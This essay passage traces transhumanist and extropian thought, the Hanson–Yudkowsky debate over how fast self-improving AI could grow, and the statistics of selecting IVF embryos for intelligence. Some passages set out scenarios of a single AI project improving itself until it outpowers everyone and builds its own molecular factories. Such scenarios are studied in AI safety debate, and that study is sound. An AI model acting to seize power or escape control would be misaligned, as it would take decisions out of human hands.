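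Max More, who emigrated from Britain to California and changed his name from O'Connor, made intelligence increase part of a creed. The first principle in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) begins with "Seeking more intelligence", wording that goes back at least to an August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces. The means he lists include drugs, computers, meditation, thinking skills and accelerated learning. An earlier definition, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, includes the phrase "acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life". In the 1998 text he says that progress sped up sharply once humans applied intelligence and science to their condition, and that extropians want to quicken it further. Artificial intelligence comes tenth in his list of fifteen technologies that he expected to speed up the transformation, well after genetic engineering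 and "intelligence intensifiers".

### A magazine, a mailing list and a shared FAQ

In the 1970s and 1980s, people interested in cryonics, longer lives and space colonies mostly belonged to separate groups. Eric Drexler gave several of these groups a common subject with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines that would build things atom by atom. Such machines might repair frozen patients and build far better computers. That year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for this technology. Max More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

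Bostrom thinks the extropians' mailing list may have mattered more than the institute's conferences. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the list began in 1991 and had thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another extropian. They could still influence the movement's texts. In September 1998, More posted a draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* to the list and asked for criticism, and he thanked a "Nicholas Bostrom" among others in the final version (More 1998).

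Politics caused some of the disagreements. In October 1997 Bostrom told the list that extropianism included something like anarcho-capitalism, the view that markets should replace the state. Max More objected that extropian principles had never required this. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) agreed and apologized. Early the next year Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of every political view. They also hoped to make transhumanism more respectable in universities.

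The association's *The Transhumanist FAQ* spread the ideas in a milder form. More than fifty people commented on drafts of it, and it describes the aim as a "broadly based consensus". Transhumanists could agree that people should be free to enhance themselves, but not on the Singularity, which by Bostrom's account some thought likely and others thought would probably never happen.

The documents only partly support the idea that these people were continuing the work of Ashby and Engelbart. Bernal wrote almost two decades before Norbert Wiener named cybernetics, so he can't have drawn on it. Wilson did, since he credits Wiener and the engineer Claude Shannon with the idea that information is the opposite of disorder. More's reading list recommends Wilson and Leary, and the word "extropy" is a play on entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Some cybernetics therefore reached the extropians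 indirectly.

The list includes dozens of books but nothing by Ashby, Wiener, Licklider or Engelbart. A reading list is limited evidence of who influenced whom, and Engelbart's influence could have come through Drexler's book, which has a chapter on hypertext, the linked documents that Engelbart helped pioneer. But on one point that mattered a great deal to Engelbart, More took nearly the opposite view. He wanted tools "that suit us rather than compelling us to conform to their workings", whereas Engelbart expected people to change along with their machines.

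### From better brains to better programs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, came to the subject as a teenager through Vinge's writing. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996) he set out the speed explosion that Chalmers later described.

Yudkowsky also considered enhancing people. In another early essay he proposed what he called Algernon's Law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. According to this law, any simple, major improvement to human intelligence must carry an evolutionary disadvantage, because otherwise natural selection would probably have made it already. If so, anyone who tries to improve a brain should expect a drawback. The law has exceptions, as Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg argued in 2009. A brain that burned 10% more energy might have killed its owner in an ancient famine, but it would do little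 harm to someone who has plenty of food.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its first aim was to hasten superintelligence by building a "seed AI" that could understand and rewrite its own program. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would be very dangerous by default, and the institute turned to making it safe.

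Yudkowsky compared the human route with the machine route in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Someone nervous about AI might prefer to scan people's brains into computers, neuron by neuron, and upgrade the copies slowly. Yudkowsky first asked whether this could be done before anyone built an AI, and then whether it would be good. Simulating every neuron faithfully takes far more computing power than running a program designed for computers, so he expected that engineers with such hardware would already have built an AI. This argument is reasonable for scanned brains, but it hardly applies to choosing embryos for their genes, which doesn't need such a computer.

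Yudkowsky made a more general argument in 2013. He pointed out that farming, science and computers had all sped up progress, although nobody could use the gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve all three, so he expected its growth curve to be much steeper than the human one. He cited human evolution as evidence that such improvements are worthwhile. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each gain.

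The first half of this argument correctly identifies a feedback path that machines have and people have lacked. In principle this path is quick, because a program can buy more hardware without waiting for a new factory. But the evolutionary evidence for the size of the return is thin. It comes from two steps in a single lineage, which is a biased sample because it produced the people asking the question. Yudkowsky himself described an alternative, the "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially more computing brings only linear gains. In that case, attempts to enhance humans with genes, drugs or implants also fail.

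Bostrom set out the fullest comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). He ranked five paths, which largely overlap with Vinge's four roads.

| Path | What Bostrom expected in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probably the first to reach full superintelligence, at a very uncertain date |
| Whole brain emulation (a scanned brain run on a computer) | Likely to work eventually, but AI would probably arrive first, perhaps by borrowing from partly understood brains |
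| Biological enhancement | Clearly feasible, especially by genetic selection, but gradual, and at best a weak form of superintelligence |
| Links between brains and computers | Unlikely to be the source of superintelligence |
| Networks and organizations | A gradual gain in collective ability that would mostly help the other paths |

His reasons were mainly about hardware and copying. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. That is a ratio of ten million, but a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because a cycle and a firing do different amounts of work. The skull also limits the size of a brain, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. And programs that share a design can share what they have learned, while each human graduate has to learn everything from the beginning.

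The claim that machines are easier to rewrite needs qualification. A seed AI would have understood its own program, but even the people who build the trained networks of 2026 only partly understand them. The remaining advantage of machines is that they are easier to experiment on. A researcher can copy a network, alter the copy, test it overnight and delete it if it gets worse. A surgeon who alters a brain has no copy to restore, and it would be monstrous to experiment on a child this way.

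AI has advanced greatly since 2014, while nobody has produced a measurably superhuman person. This supports Bostrom's view that AI is a faster path to superintelligence than human enhancement. It is weaker evidence for runaway growth in intelligence, because people also spent far more money on AI than on enhancing humans.

Only part of the movement changed direction. In his 2005 history, Bostrom wrote that transhumanism did not depend on superintelligence or other radical technologies. He listed genetic tests on embryos, memory drugs and better interfaces as things that already existed or would arrive within decades. Yudkowsky returned to human enhancement in the 2020s as a safer alternative to building superintelligent machines.

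### The charge of eugenics

Critics changed their target as the movement changed its focus. In the early 2000s they attacked human enhancement. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea because he thought enhancement could destroy the quality all humans share that gives them equal rights. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity.

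By 2024 critics were mainly targeting AI. In *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to seven connected ideologies. Three are transhumanism, extropianism and the belief in a coming Singularity. The others are cosmism, which aims to spread mind through space; the rationalism of the online community that Yudkowsky helped to found; effective altruism, the search for the most effective ways of doing good; and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argued that the bundle descends from Anglo-American eugenics and retains its ranking of people by intelligence. They also objected that engineers cannot test the safety of a machine meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test against.

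The evidence that transhumanism descends from eugenics varies considerably from one thinker to another. It is strongest for Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after he published the essay that popularized the word "transhumanism". In the essay he called for "quality of people, not mere quantity" and for a policy to restrain population growth, though nearly all his remedies were social. Bernal thought the eugenicists too modest because they could perfect the species but never alter it. But this does little to distance him from eugenics, since later in his book he imagined the transformed minority keeping everyone else in a well-managed human zoo.

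Philosophy for Life's *Timothy Leary's psychedelic eugenics* finds a genetic hierarchy in Leary's books of the 1970s, in which most of humanity is less evolved than Leary himself. Wilson's article repeats without objection Leary's theory that the hardier and more innovative genes had been migrating west for millennia and were now collecting on the American West Coast. More's principles are harder to fit into this history of eugenics, because they reject coercion even for "the good of the whole", and state programmes of sterilization and selective breeding depended on coercion.

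In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a 1996 message to the mailing list in which he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racist slur. He repudiated the message and wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. One message is not enough to judge what thousands of subscribers believed, but the subject was familiar enough that the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* included a question about extropians' position on racism and eugenics.

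Much of the disagreement depends on what made eugenics wrong. Transhumanists usually blame force and racism, and so see a parent's free choice as different. Their critics say that ranking people was also wrong, and that a choice is not very free when schools and employers reward one kind of child. Both sides could agree on the facts about Huxley and still disagree about a couple choosing an embryo today.

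Another reply is that the TESCREAL label joins philosophies that contradict one another. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes argued this in 2023, and also wrote that the label works like a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a transhumanist who wants governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. The writer Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024. The complaint has merit, since the bundle includes people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to ban it. Gebru and Torres can answer that these people may still share assumptions, above all that superintelligence is possible and would decide humanity's future.

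There is good evidence that the movement influenced the AI companies. The founders of DeepMind met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's conference in 2010. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the movement's ideas give technology billionaires a flattering excuse to ignore present problems, and that the forecasts behind them are scientifically weak. Only the second charge matters for takeoff. The movement's influence can explain why investors paid for AGI research, but the strength of the feedback has to be measured in that research.

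## The dispute over minds and economies, 1998 to 2013

Some of the earliest doubts about the strength of the feedback came from transhumanists themselves. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the extropians' mailing list, invited 34 people to criticize Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen of them sent comments, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the list for two weeks in September. Good and the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian were invited but did not contribute, so the economic objections came mainly from Hanson and Max More. More himself looked forward to becoming superintelligent. Chislenko (1998), another commenter, quoted a description of the Singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview" when he announced the published discussion.

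Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people had used one word for: Verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (minds greater than human ones appear) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what comes next). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but any of them could be true without the others. Bostrom thought Unpredictability was probably false, and harmful because people who believed it would have no reason to try to influence events. He expected the values of whoever built the first superintelligence to determine much of what followed. Hanson and More attacked Verticality, the only one of the three claims that concerns the speed of takeoff.

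### Whether smarter minds speed up progress

Hanson began with an engineer who works on making herself 1% smarter. If the first 1% gain takes a year and every later gain is just as hard, each one lets her finish the next slightly sooner. Her ability doubles after about 51 years, doubles again after another 25, and becomes infinite in year 101. But if each gain is 1% harder than the last, the added difficulty cancels the added ability, and every doubling takes about 70 years. If each gain is 2% harder, the first doubling takes about 100 years and the second about 200.

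Hanson thought improving intelligence would get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so extra years of schooling eventually add less. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century, but not at an increasing rate. For decades, better and better computers had in effect made engineers smarter without accelerating Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

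The IQ evidence is weak. Apart from the problems with IQ as a scale, the rise had little to do with smarter people working on how to raise IQ, so it hardly tests the feedback loop. The chip engineers are a better test, because they used each generation of chips to design the next. Damien Sullivan, another commenter, described this loop on the mailing list and asked whether improving it further would make progress explosive or only exponential. He saw no reason to expect an explosion. Regular doubling corresponds to k = 1 in the growth equation, which means the feedback was strong enough to keep growth exponential despite rising difficulty, but not to make it explosive. Even this may overstate the strength of the feedback, since chip companies also hired far more engineers over the period.

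Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in thinking speed has a level effect, meaning that it makes some kinds of production cheaper and so raises output once. He admitted that growth seems to speed up as the world economy gets larger, in which case a one-time gain would have some lasting effect on the growth rate. But that process had been running for millennia, so he thought it gave no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

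In *Singularity*, a post to the list, Hanson (1998) took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors, whether brains or chips. Hanson pointed out that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster. This is true, but it shows only that progress can accelerate without faster brains, not what faster brains would do. He added that processors had become much faster over the past century without much effect on progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson found this plausible, and estimated that the economy might double every two years if computers came to do most of the thinking and kept improving at the usual rate. That would have been about ten times the pace of the 1990s, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough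 to be what Vinge had in mind.

Hanson considered Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which computers design faster computers, the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth he had seen. It depends on the assumption that the time chips take to double in speed falls in proportion to the thinking that goes into them. Hanson doubted this, writing that nobody would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry doubled its research staff the next year.

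Yudkowsky, who was 19, answered that he had meant the speed explosion only as an illustration. He expected a Singularity because he thought he could bring one about. He believed he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Nobody could check this estimate, but it explains why he gave little weight to economic trends.

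In the discussion, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past progress. He did not defend any particular speed. Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did. In another post headed *Singularity*, he said he had never claimed that the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had no coherent argument for it.

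Vinge ranked the possibilities, while calling it foolish to bet. He thought a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing was most likely. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complex systems. Intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third with a gentle merging of people and their technology into a single superorganism. Five years earlier he had called IA a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, but now he thought it less likely than no Singularity at all.

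### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

More was confident that people would build human-level AI, but doubted that far greater intelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not used it to make themselves smarter. A machine that thought like a very fast human would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also have a human's limited imagination, and might not choose to work on intelligence.

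Max More had even stronger doubts that a superintelligence could transform the world within weeks, and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and would have to deal with companies, other machines and people, most of whom would work at their own pace. Businesses had bought computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work.

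His argument depends on how many superintelligences there are and how much better they are than people. He thought that a few would make little difference to the whole economy, and that millions working together would bring very fast progress but no break in history. He thought the most likely outcome was a closer integration of people and machines, which could spread quickly because its users would already have jobs, money and colleagues. This is one advantage of human enhancement over a machine working alone.

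More's strongest point is that physical processes take time. A drug designed in a second still has to go through years of trials. This point applies less to work done entirely on computers, which is largely what writing better AI programs involves. An explosion could therefore occur inside the laboratory with only a surge outside it, at least for a while. The disagreement was also partly about words. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a later dialogue, lists a surge into a posthuman era as one of several kinds of Singularity.

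### Hanson's two modes of growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had already worked out what economic conditions a Singularity would require. He treats growth as a matter of investment. By capital he means anything that helps produce what people want, including a musician's skill. People can use capital to make things to consume or to make more capital, and the economy grows faster when they put a larger share into making capital or that capital yields more.

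The first step is to work out what return investors require. Hanson assumed that people value a benefit about 3% less for each year they have to wait, which halves its value in 23 years. He traced this to evolution, because a child who receives the benefit a generation later carries only half of the parent's genes. People also care less about extra money if they expect to be richer when it arrives. This gives the rule

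required return = 3% + yearly growth in consumption per person

In 1995 consumption per person was growing by about 2% a year, so investors required a 5% return. But investments also benefit people who didn't pay for them, such as competitors who copy a new product. Hanson guessed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors receive half of the total benefit, so a project had to yield 10% in total to pay its investors 5%. With population growing by 1.4% a year, the whole economy was growing by 3.4%. If capital yielded 10%, that growth required about 34% of capital to go into making more capital.

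This share has a ceiling of about 50%. When growth is very fast, the 3% for waiting hardly matters, so the return that investors require is about equal to the growth rate. Investors receive half of what their capital yields, and growth equals the yield multiplied by the share invested, so the return and the growth rate can match only if the share is about half. In 1995 the share was 34%, or 68% of the ceiling. The other rows of the table show what Hanson's equations give closer to the ceiling, with population growth still at 1.4%.

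| Share invested, as a percentage of the ceiling | Return to investors | Growth of the world economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 5% a year | 3.4% a year | 20 years |
| 80% | 8% | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 90% | 16% | 14.4% | 5 years |
| 95% | 32% | 30.4% | 2.3 years |
| 99% | 160% | 158% | 5 months |

(Hanson's printed formula for growth per person actually gives the growth of the whole economy, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this slip.)

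In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to invest a larger share, and returns hardly rise. In the fast mode, the share invested is already near its ceiling, so better technology raises returns and growth instead.

To move the economy from one mode to the other, a technology has to raise the return on the worst project anyone still undertakes. Improving the best projects isn't enough, because rivals compete for them. If a new kind of car promises its maker 30% a year, several companies will start early and overspend to be first, until the expected return is no better than elsewhere. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose control of operating systems gave it very profitable opportunities in the 1990s. Several companies had once competed for that position, and the expected profits had made them try harder. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore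 have no effect on growth.

A technology that improves nearly every project still faces bottlenecks. Hanson pointed out that even if generating electricity were free, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what customers pay is for delivery. Projects also need land, raw materials, trained staff and official approval.

Greater intelligence is one of the better candidates for such a technology, since nearly every project needs skilled people. Hanson came to a similar view about machines. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he expected a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and wrote that machines with human-level intelligence could cause it. Unlike a drug that helped only geneticists, a machine that can do almost any job improves almost every project, including the worst.

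In 1998 Hanson did not expect any single technology to be enough, but thought all of them together might be. By his estimates, the share invested rose from 34% of the ceiling in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate it would come close to the ceiling around 2150.

This date is unreliable, partly because the 1825 figure comes from seven countries and the 1995 figure from more than a hundred. The percentage is also the growth rate of the whole economy divided by the return investors require, so slower population growth lowers it. World population now grows by less than 1% a year. If consumption per person still grows by 2%, the percentage is about 58%, which means the world has moved away from the fast mode since 1995. The model also assumes that investors will be as impatient as evolution made them, but people who expected to live for a thousand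 years might well be more patient.

### One project or a whole economy

In the 1998 symposium, Anders Sandberg had asked how small a group could be and still keep developing new technology indefinitely by itself. A new product may need specialists from many fields, so a small group that wants to lead in everything has to hire them and stops being small. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

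Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over much the same question in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself until it was more powerful than everyone else combined. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest in a company with a similar plan. The company would work in private, using its tools to improve one another until it could take over the world. For example, a better lathe would make better drills, which would then make a better lathe. Hanson agreed that tools can improve together very quickly when the loops are short and the effects strong. But he wrote that these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

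Hanson then named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying such a plan. Engelbart had understood unusually early that computer tools could improve one another, yet his laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". The mouse and the display screen helped the researchers with part of their work, but did not change the brains that did the thinking. This is a good explanation of why the laboratory did not take off, but it doesn't show that a loop which includes the brain would, because that loop might have slow steps of its own.

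Hanson answered more generally that useful abilities accumulate in many places and that their owners trade them. Suppose one AI company develops the best system for recognizing images and another the best system for planning. Each can gain more by selling its own system and buying the other's than by building everything itself. Both improve, and so do their customers, but neither gets far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects could trade like this, because a component designed for one artificial mind might be useless in another. The size of one project's lead therefore depends on how easily others can buy, copy or rediscover what it has learned.

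### Growth with the brain held fixed

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned his side of the dispute into a research programme. It starts from his point that people, unlike an AI, have never been able to use the gains from progress to build better brains. He therefore thought that an AI would grow faster than the rates economists had measured.

Yudkowsky borrowed an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to explain why old trends might mislead. For years governments had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When they tried to reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation, workers and employers came to expect it, and the old relationship, which had depended on their expectations, broke down. Yudkowsky thought that Moore's law similarly depended on the speed of human engineers. Engineers who thought a million times faster would do a year of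 thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as would fit between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. He asked whether anyone would still expect them to take eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips.

They surely wouldn't take as long, but they might not be a million times faster. They would still have to build and test each chip, so they would meet the same kind of limit as Engelbart's group, unless they also found quicker ways to do that.

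Hanson preferred an "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from a theory of how this one will work. The psychologists who introduced the term found that people usually predict better this way. For example, people best predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by remembering when they finished last year. Hanson used the large economic transitions of the past as his similar cases, and he distrusted new concepts that nobody had tested on familiar matters. Yudkowsky replied that next year's shopping resembles last year's much more closely than self-improving AI resembles farming. He also noted that different people choose different comparisons. For example, Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, while one online commenter grouped the Singularity with other predicted new worlds, none of which had arrived.

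Both criticisms are sound. The choice of comparison partly determines the answer, and anyone who invents quantities such as the "difficulty" of chip design can give them whatever values suit their argument. Yudkowsky admitted that his approach could predict only that the change would be sharply upwards, not its date or rate.

Hanson had modelled an economy in which companies copy scanned human minds onto computers, and so can add skilled workers as fast as they can buy hardware. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important gains. He argued that extra computing power would be more useful for making minds larger or faster than for adding more of them, and most useful for running better-designed minds. He compared this to the way no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. In a reply to a draft of the paper, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean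 considering it negligible, and that every model leaves out something important.

Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution also included a comparison with chimpanzees. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important in planning. He suspected that better mental algorithms explain more of the difference in intelligence than brain size does, because if size had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner.

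Hanson had already given a different explanation of human success in his 1998 comment, where he argued that the decisive step was general language, which let useful inventions spread quickly from one group to another. On this account, a million humans who share what they know are vastly more productive than a million chimpanzees who can't, even though one human brain isn't vastly more productive than one chimpanzee brain. A person who grew up alone without language would probably invent very little, which supports Hanson, but Yudkowsky's view is supported by the fact that chimpanzees raised among people don't learn engineering. The improved brain and the shared knowledge seem to have been useful mainly in combination.

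This evidence also does not fully support Yudkowsky's conclusion. The fossil record may help show how hard brains are to improve, but it contains no example of the feedback itself, because natural selection improved the brain and no hominid ever used a better brain to design the next one.

Yudkowsky's evidence from chess is easier to measure. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop computer with about a fifth of that power. With a lead of 500 points, Rybka's expected score against Deep Blue would be about 95%. Better software alone can therefore produce large gains. But people made these gains, and Yudkowsky himself noted that chess programs improved especially fast once programmers began to publish their code, so the example also supports Hanson's belief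 in shared progress.

### What later events have favoured

Later events support Hanson's doubt that one small project would leave everyone else behind. Several companies now have AI systems of broadly similar ability. They depend on the same few chip manufacturers, on enormous investment, and on methods that researchers at other companies published. They also sell access to their systems, much as Hanson expected. This evidence is not conclusive, because Yudkowsky's scenario allows a long period of ordinary competition before one system passes the critical point.

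On generality, later developments have fit Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. In 1998 Hanson praised Cyc, a system whose builders entered everyday knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, and in 2008 he still thought this approach promising. Trained networks have since overtaken it, and a single network can now write programs, summarize contracts and answer medical questions without buying a separate component for each task. But these networks learned mostly from text written by millions of people, so Hanson was right that an AI would need a vast stock of accumulated knowledge.

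In 2017 the AI company DeepMind produced a Go program that learned without studying any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method could surpass centuries of human knowledge very quickly. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task. The program could also play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who had won, while most scientific research does not allow so many trials with immediate results.

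One step in Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario has held up poorly. He imagined that a self-improving AI would become intelligent enough to predict the shapes of proteins, and would then use custom proteins to build its own molecular factories. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program that could not improve itself, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins, but no molecular factories followed. Biologists still have to make proteins and test them, which is the kind of delay More had in mind.

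The world economy also supports More so far. It still grows by about 3% a year, although AI systems now do many tasks that once required educated people. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about AI that drives its own improvement, and that has only begun. The 26% of research and development work that Anthropic credits to its AI systems shows that AI now contributes to building AI, but not how much faster the work goes as a result. If the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster even if the AI did its share instantly. Hanson's 1998 objection also remains open, because nobody yet knows whether each further 1% improvement is getting harder to find more quickly than the systems are getting better at finding it.

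## Genetic enhancement, and its use as an alternative to machine superintelligence

Genetic enhancement would begin to let people use progress to build better brains, which Yudkowsky said they had never been able to do. Its simplest form, embryo selection, needs little new technology. During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics already test a few cells from each embryo so that parents can avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if parents chose the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. They expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and much larger ones if laboratories learned to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

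### The best of several embryos

Each embryo gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a couple's embryos differ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the genetic component of IQ among these embryos follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. One can get this figure by assuming that genes account for half of the variance in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points and therefore a variance of 225, so the genetic half is 112.5. Roughly half of that is variance among children of the same parents, which gives 56.25, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5.

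Choosing the best embryo is then like keeping the highest of n random draws:

gain = (expected best of n draws, in standard deviations above average) × 7.5

The better of two embryos is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 4.2 IQ points. The average gain is 11.5 points for the best of 10, 18.8 for the best of 100, and 24.3 for the best of 1,000. The gain grows slowly because each additional embryo is less likely to exceed the best so far. The chance falls from one in two for the second embryo to one in a thousand for the thousandth.

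These figures assume that someone can read an embryo's genetic potential perfectly. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) noted that nobody had yet identified the relevant genes, but predicted that this would change within five to ten years. Ten years later, companies sell predictions of intelligence, but their accuracy is still far from perfect.

### What a real score can do

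The predictions come from polygenic scores. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results, estimate the tiny effect of each genetic variant, and add up the effects of the variants that an embryo carries. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score based on data from about 235,000 people, which accounted for 4.3% of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men.

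The gain from an imperfect score is the gain from a perfect one multiplied by the correlation between the imperfect score and the true genetic value. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, a perfect score would account for 50% of the variation, so a score that accounts for 4.3% has a correlation of √(4.3/50), or about 0.29. This reduces the gain from ten embryos to 3.4 points and the gain from five to 2.6.

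Karavani and colleagues tested the theory on simulated embryos because real ones would take decades to grow up. They paired the Greek men's genomes at random, as if they were couples, and shuffled the DNA as reproduction does to produce ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The best of ten scored about 3 points above the average. The best of five, the usual number of embryos from one round of IVF, scored about 2.5 points above it.

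The expected gain grows with the square root of the variation a score explains, so quadrupling the explained variation only doubles the gain. Individual results would remain very uncertain even with a better score. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, and assumed that this score and the parents' IQs together captured all the genetic influences on IQ. An average couple choosing from ten embryos could then expect a child with an IQ of about 106. But the 95% range would be 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

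The same researchers also looked at 28 large families with adult children. They had no intelligence scores for these families, so they used height, which DNA predicted much better than intelligence. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won't work* reports that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

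IVF reduces the gain further, since the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may be miscarried. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimated that selecting from ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points with the best polygenic score available in 2016. Once the analysis allowed for these losses and for the number of eggs real patients produce, the estimate fell to 0.39 points in one group of patients and 0.68 in another.

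### What companies sell in 2026

Several American companies now score embryos, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*). Herasight's scores cover height, longevity and IQ, according to Stein (2026) in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*.

Nucleus made the boldest claim in September 2026, announcing that its new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents without a score would choose an embryo at random, so the expected gain from choosing the best one is half the gap, about 7 points. The table compares this claim with the earlier figures. Nucleus gives estimates for five and ten embryos, and the other entries in its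 column extrapolate from these using the formula.

| Embryos | Perfect prediction | Score from 2019 | Nucleus's claim in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.7 |

Live Science points out that many of the effects in polygenic scores are not biological, because people with similar genes also tend to live in similar places and circumstances. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, and comparing siblings removes most of this problem because they usually grow up in the same home. But the siblings were all of European ancestry, and scores usually predict less well for other groups. The "IQ" measure was also a single test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

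Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation in ability between siblings, after adjusting for the unreliability of the test. A simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used 14% as the most that genes could explain, which gives an upper bound of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. One person's results on two tests can differ by more than that, roughly 8 points. The adjustment might explain why Nucleus claims more than this upper bound. The two estimates for ten embryos are only about a point apart, and both are about twice the 2019 estimate.

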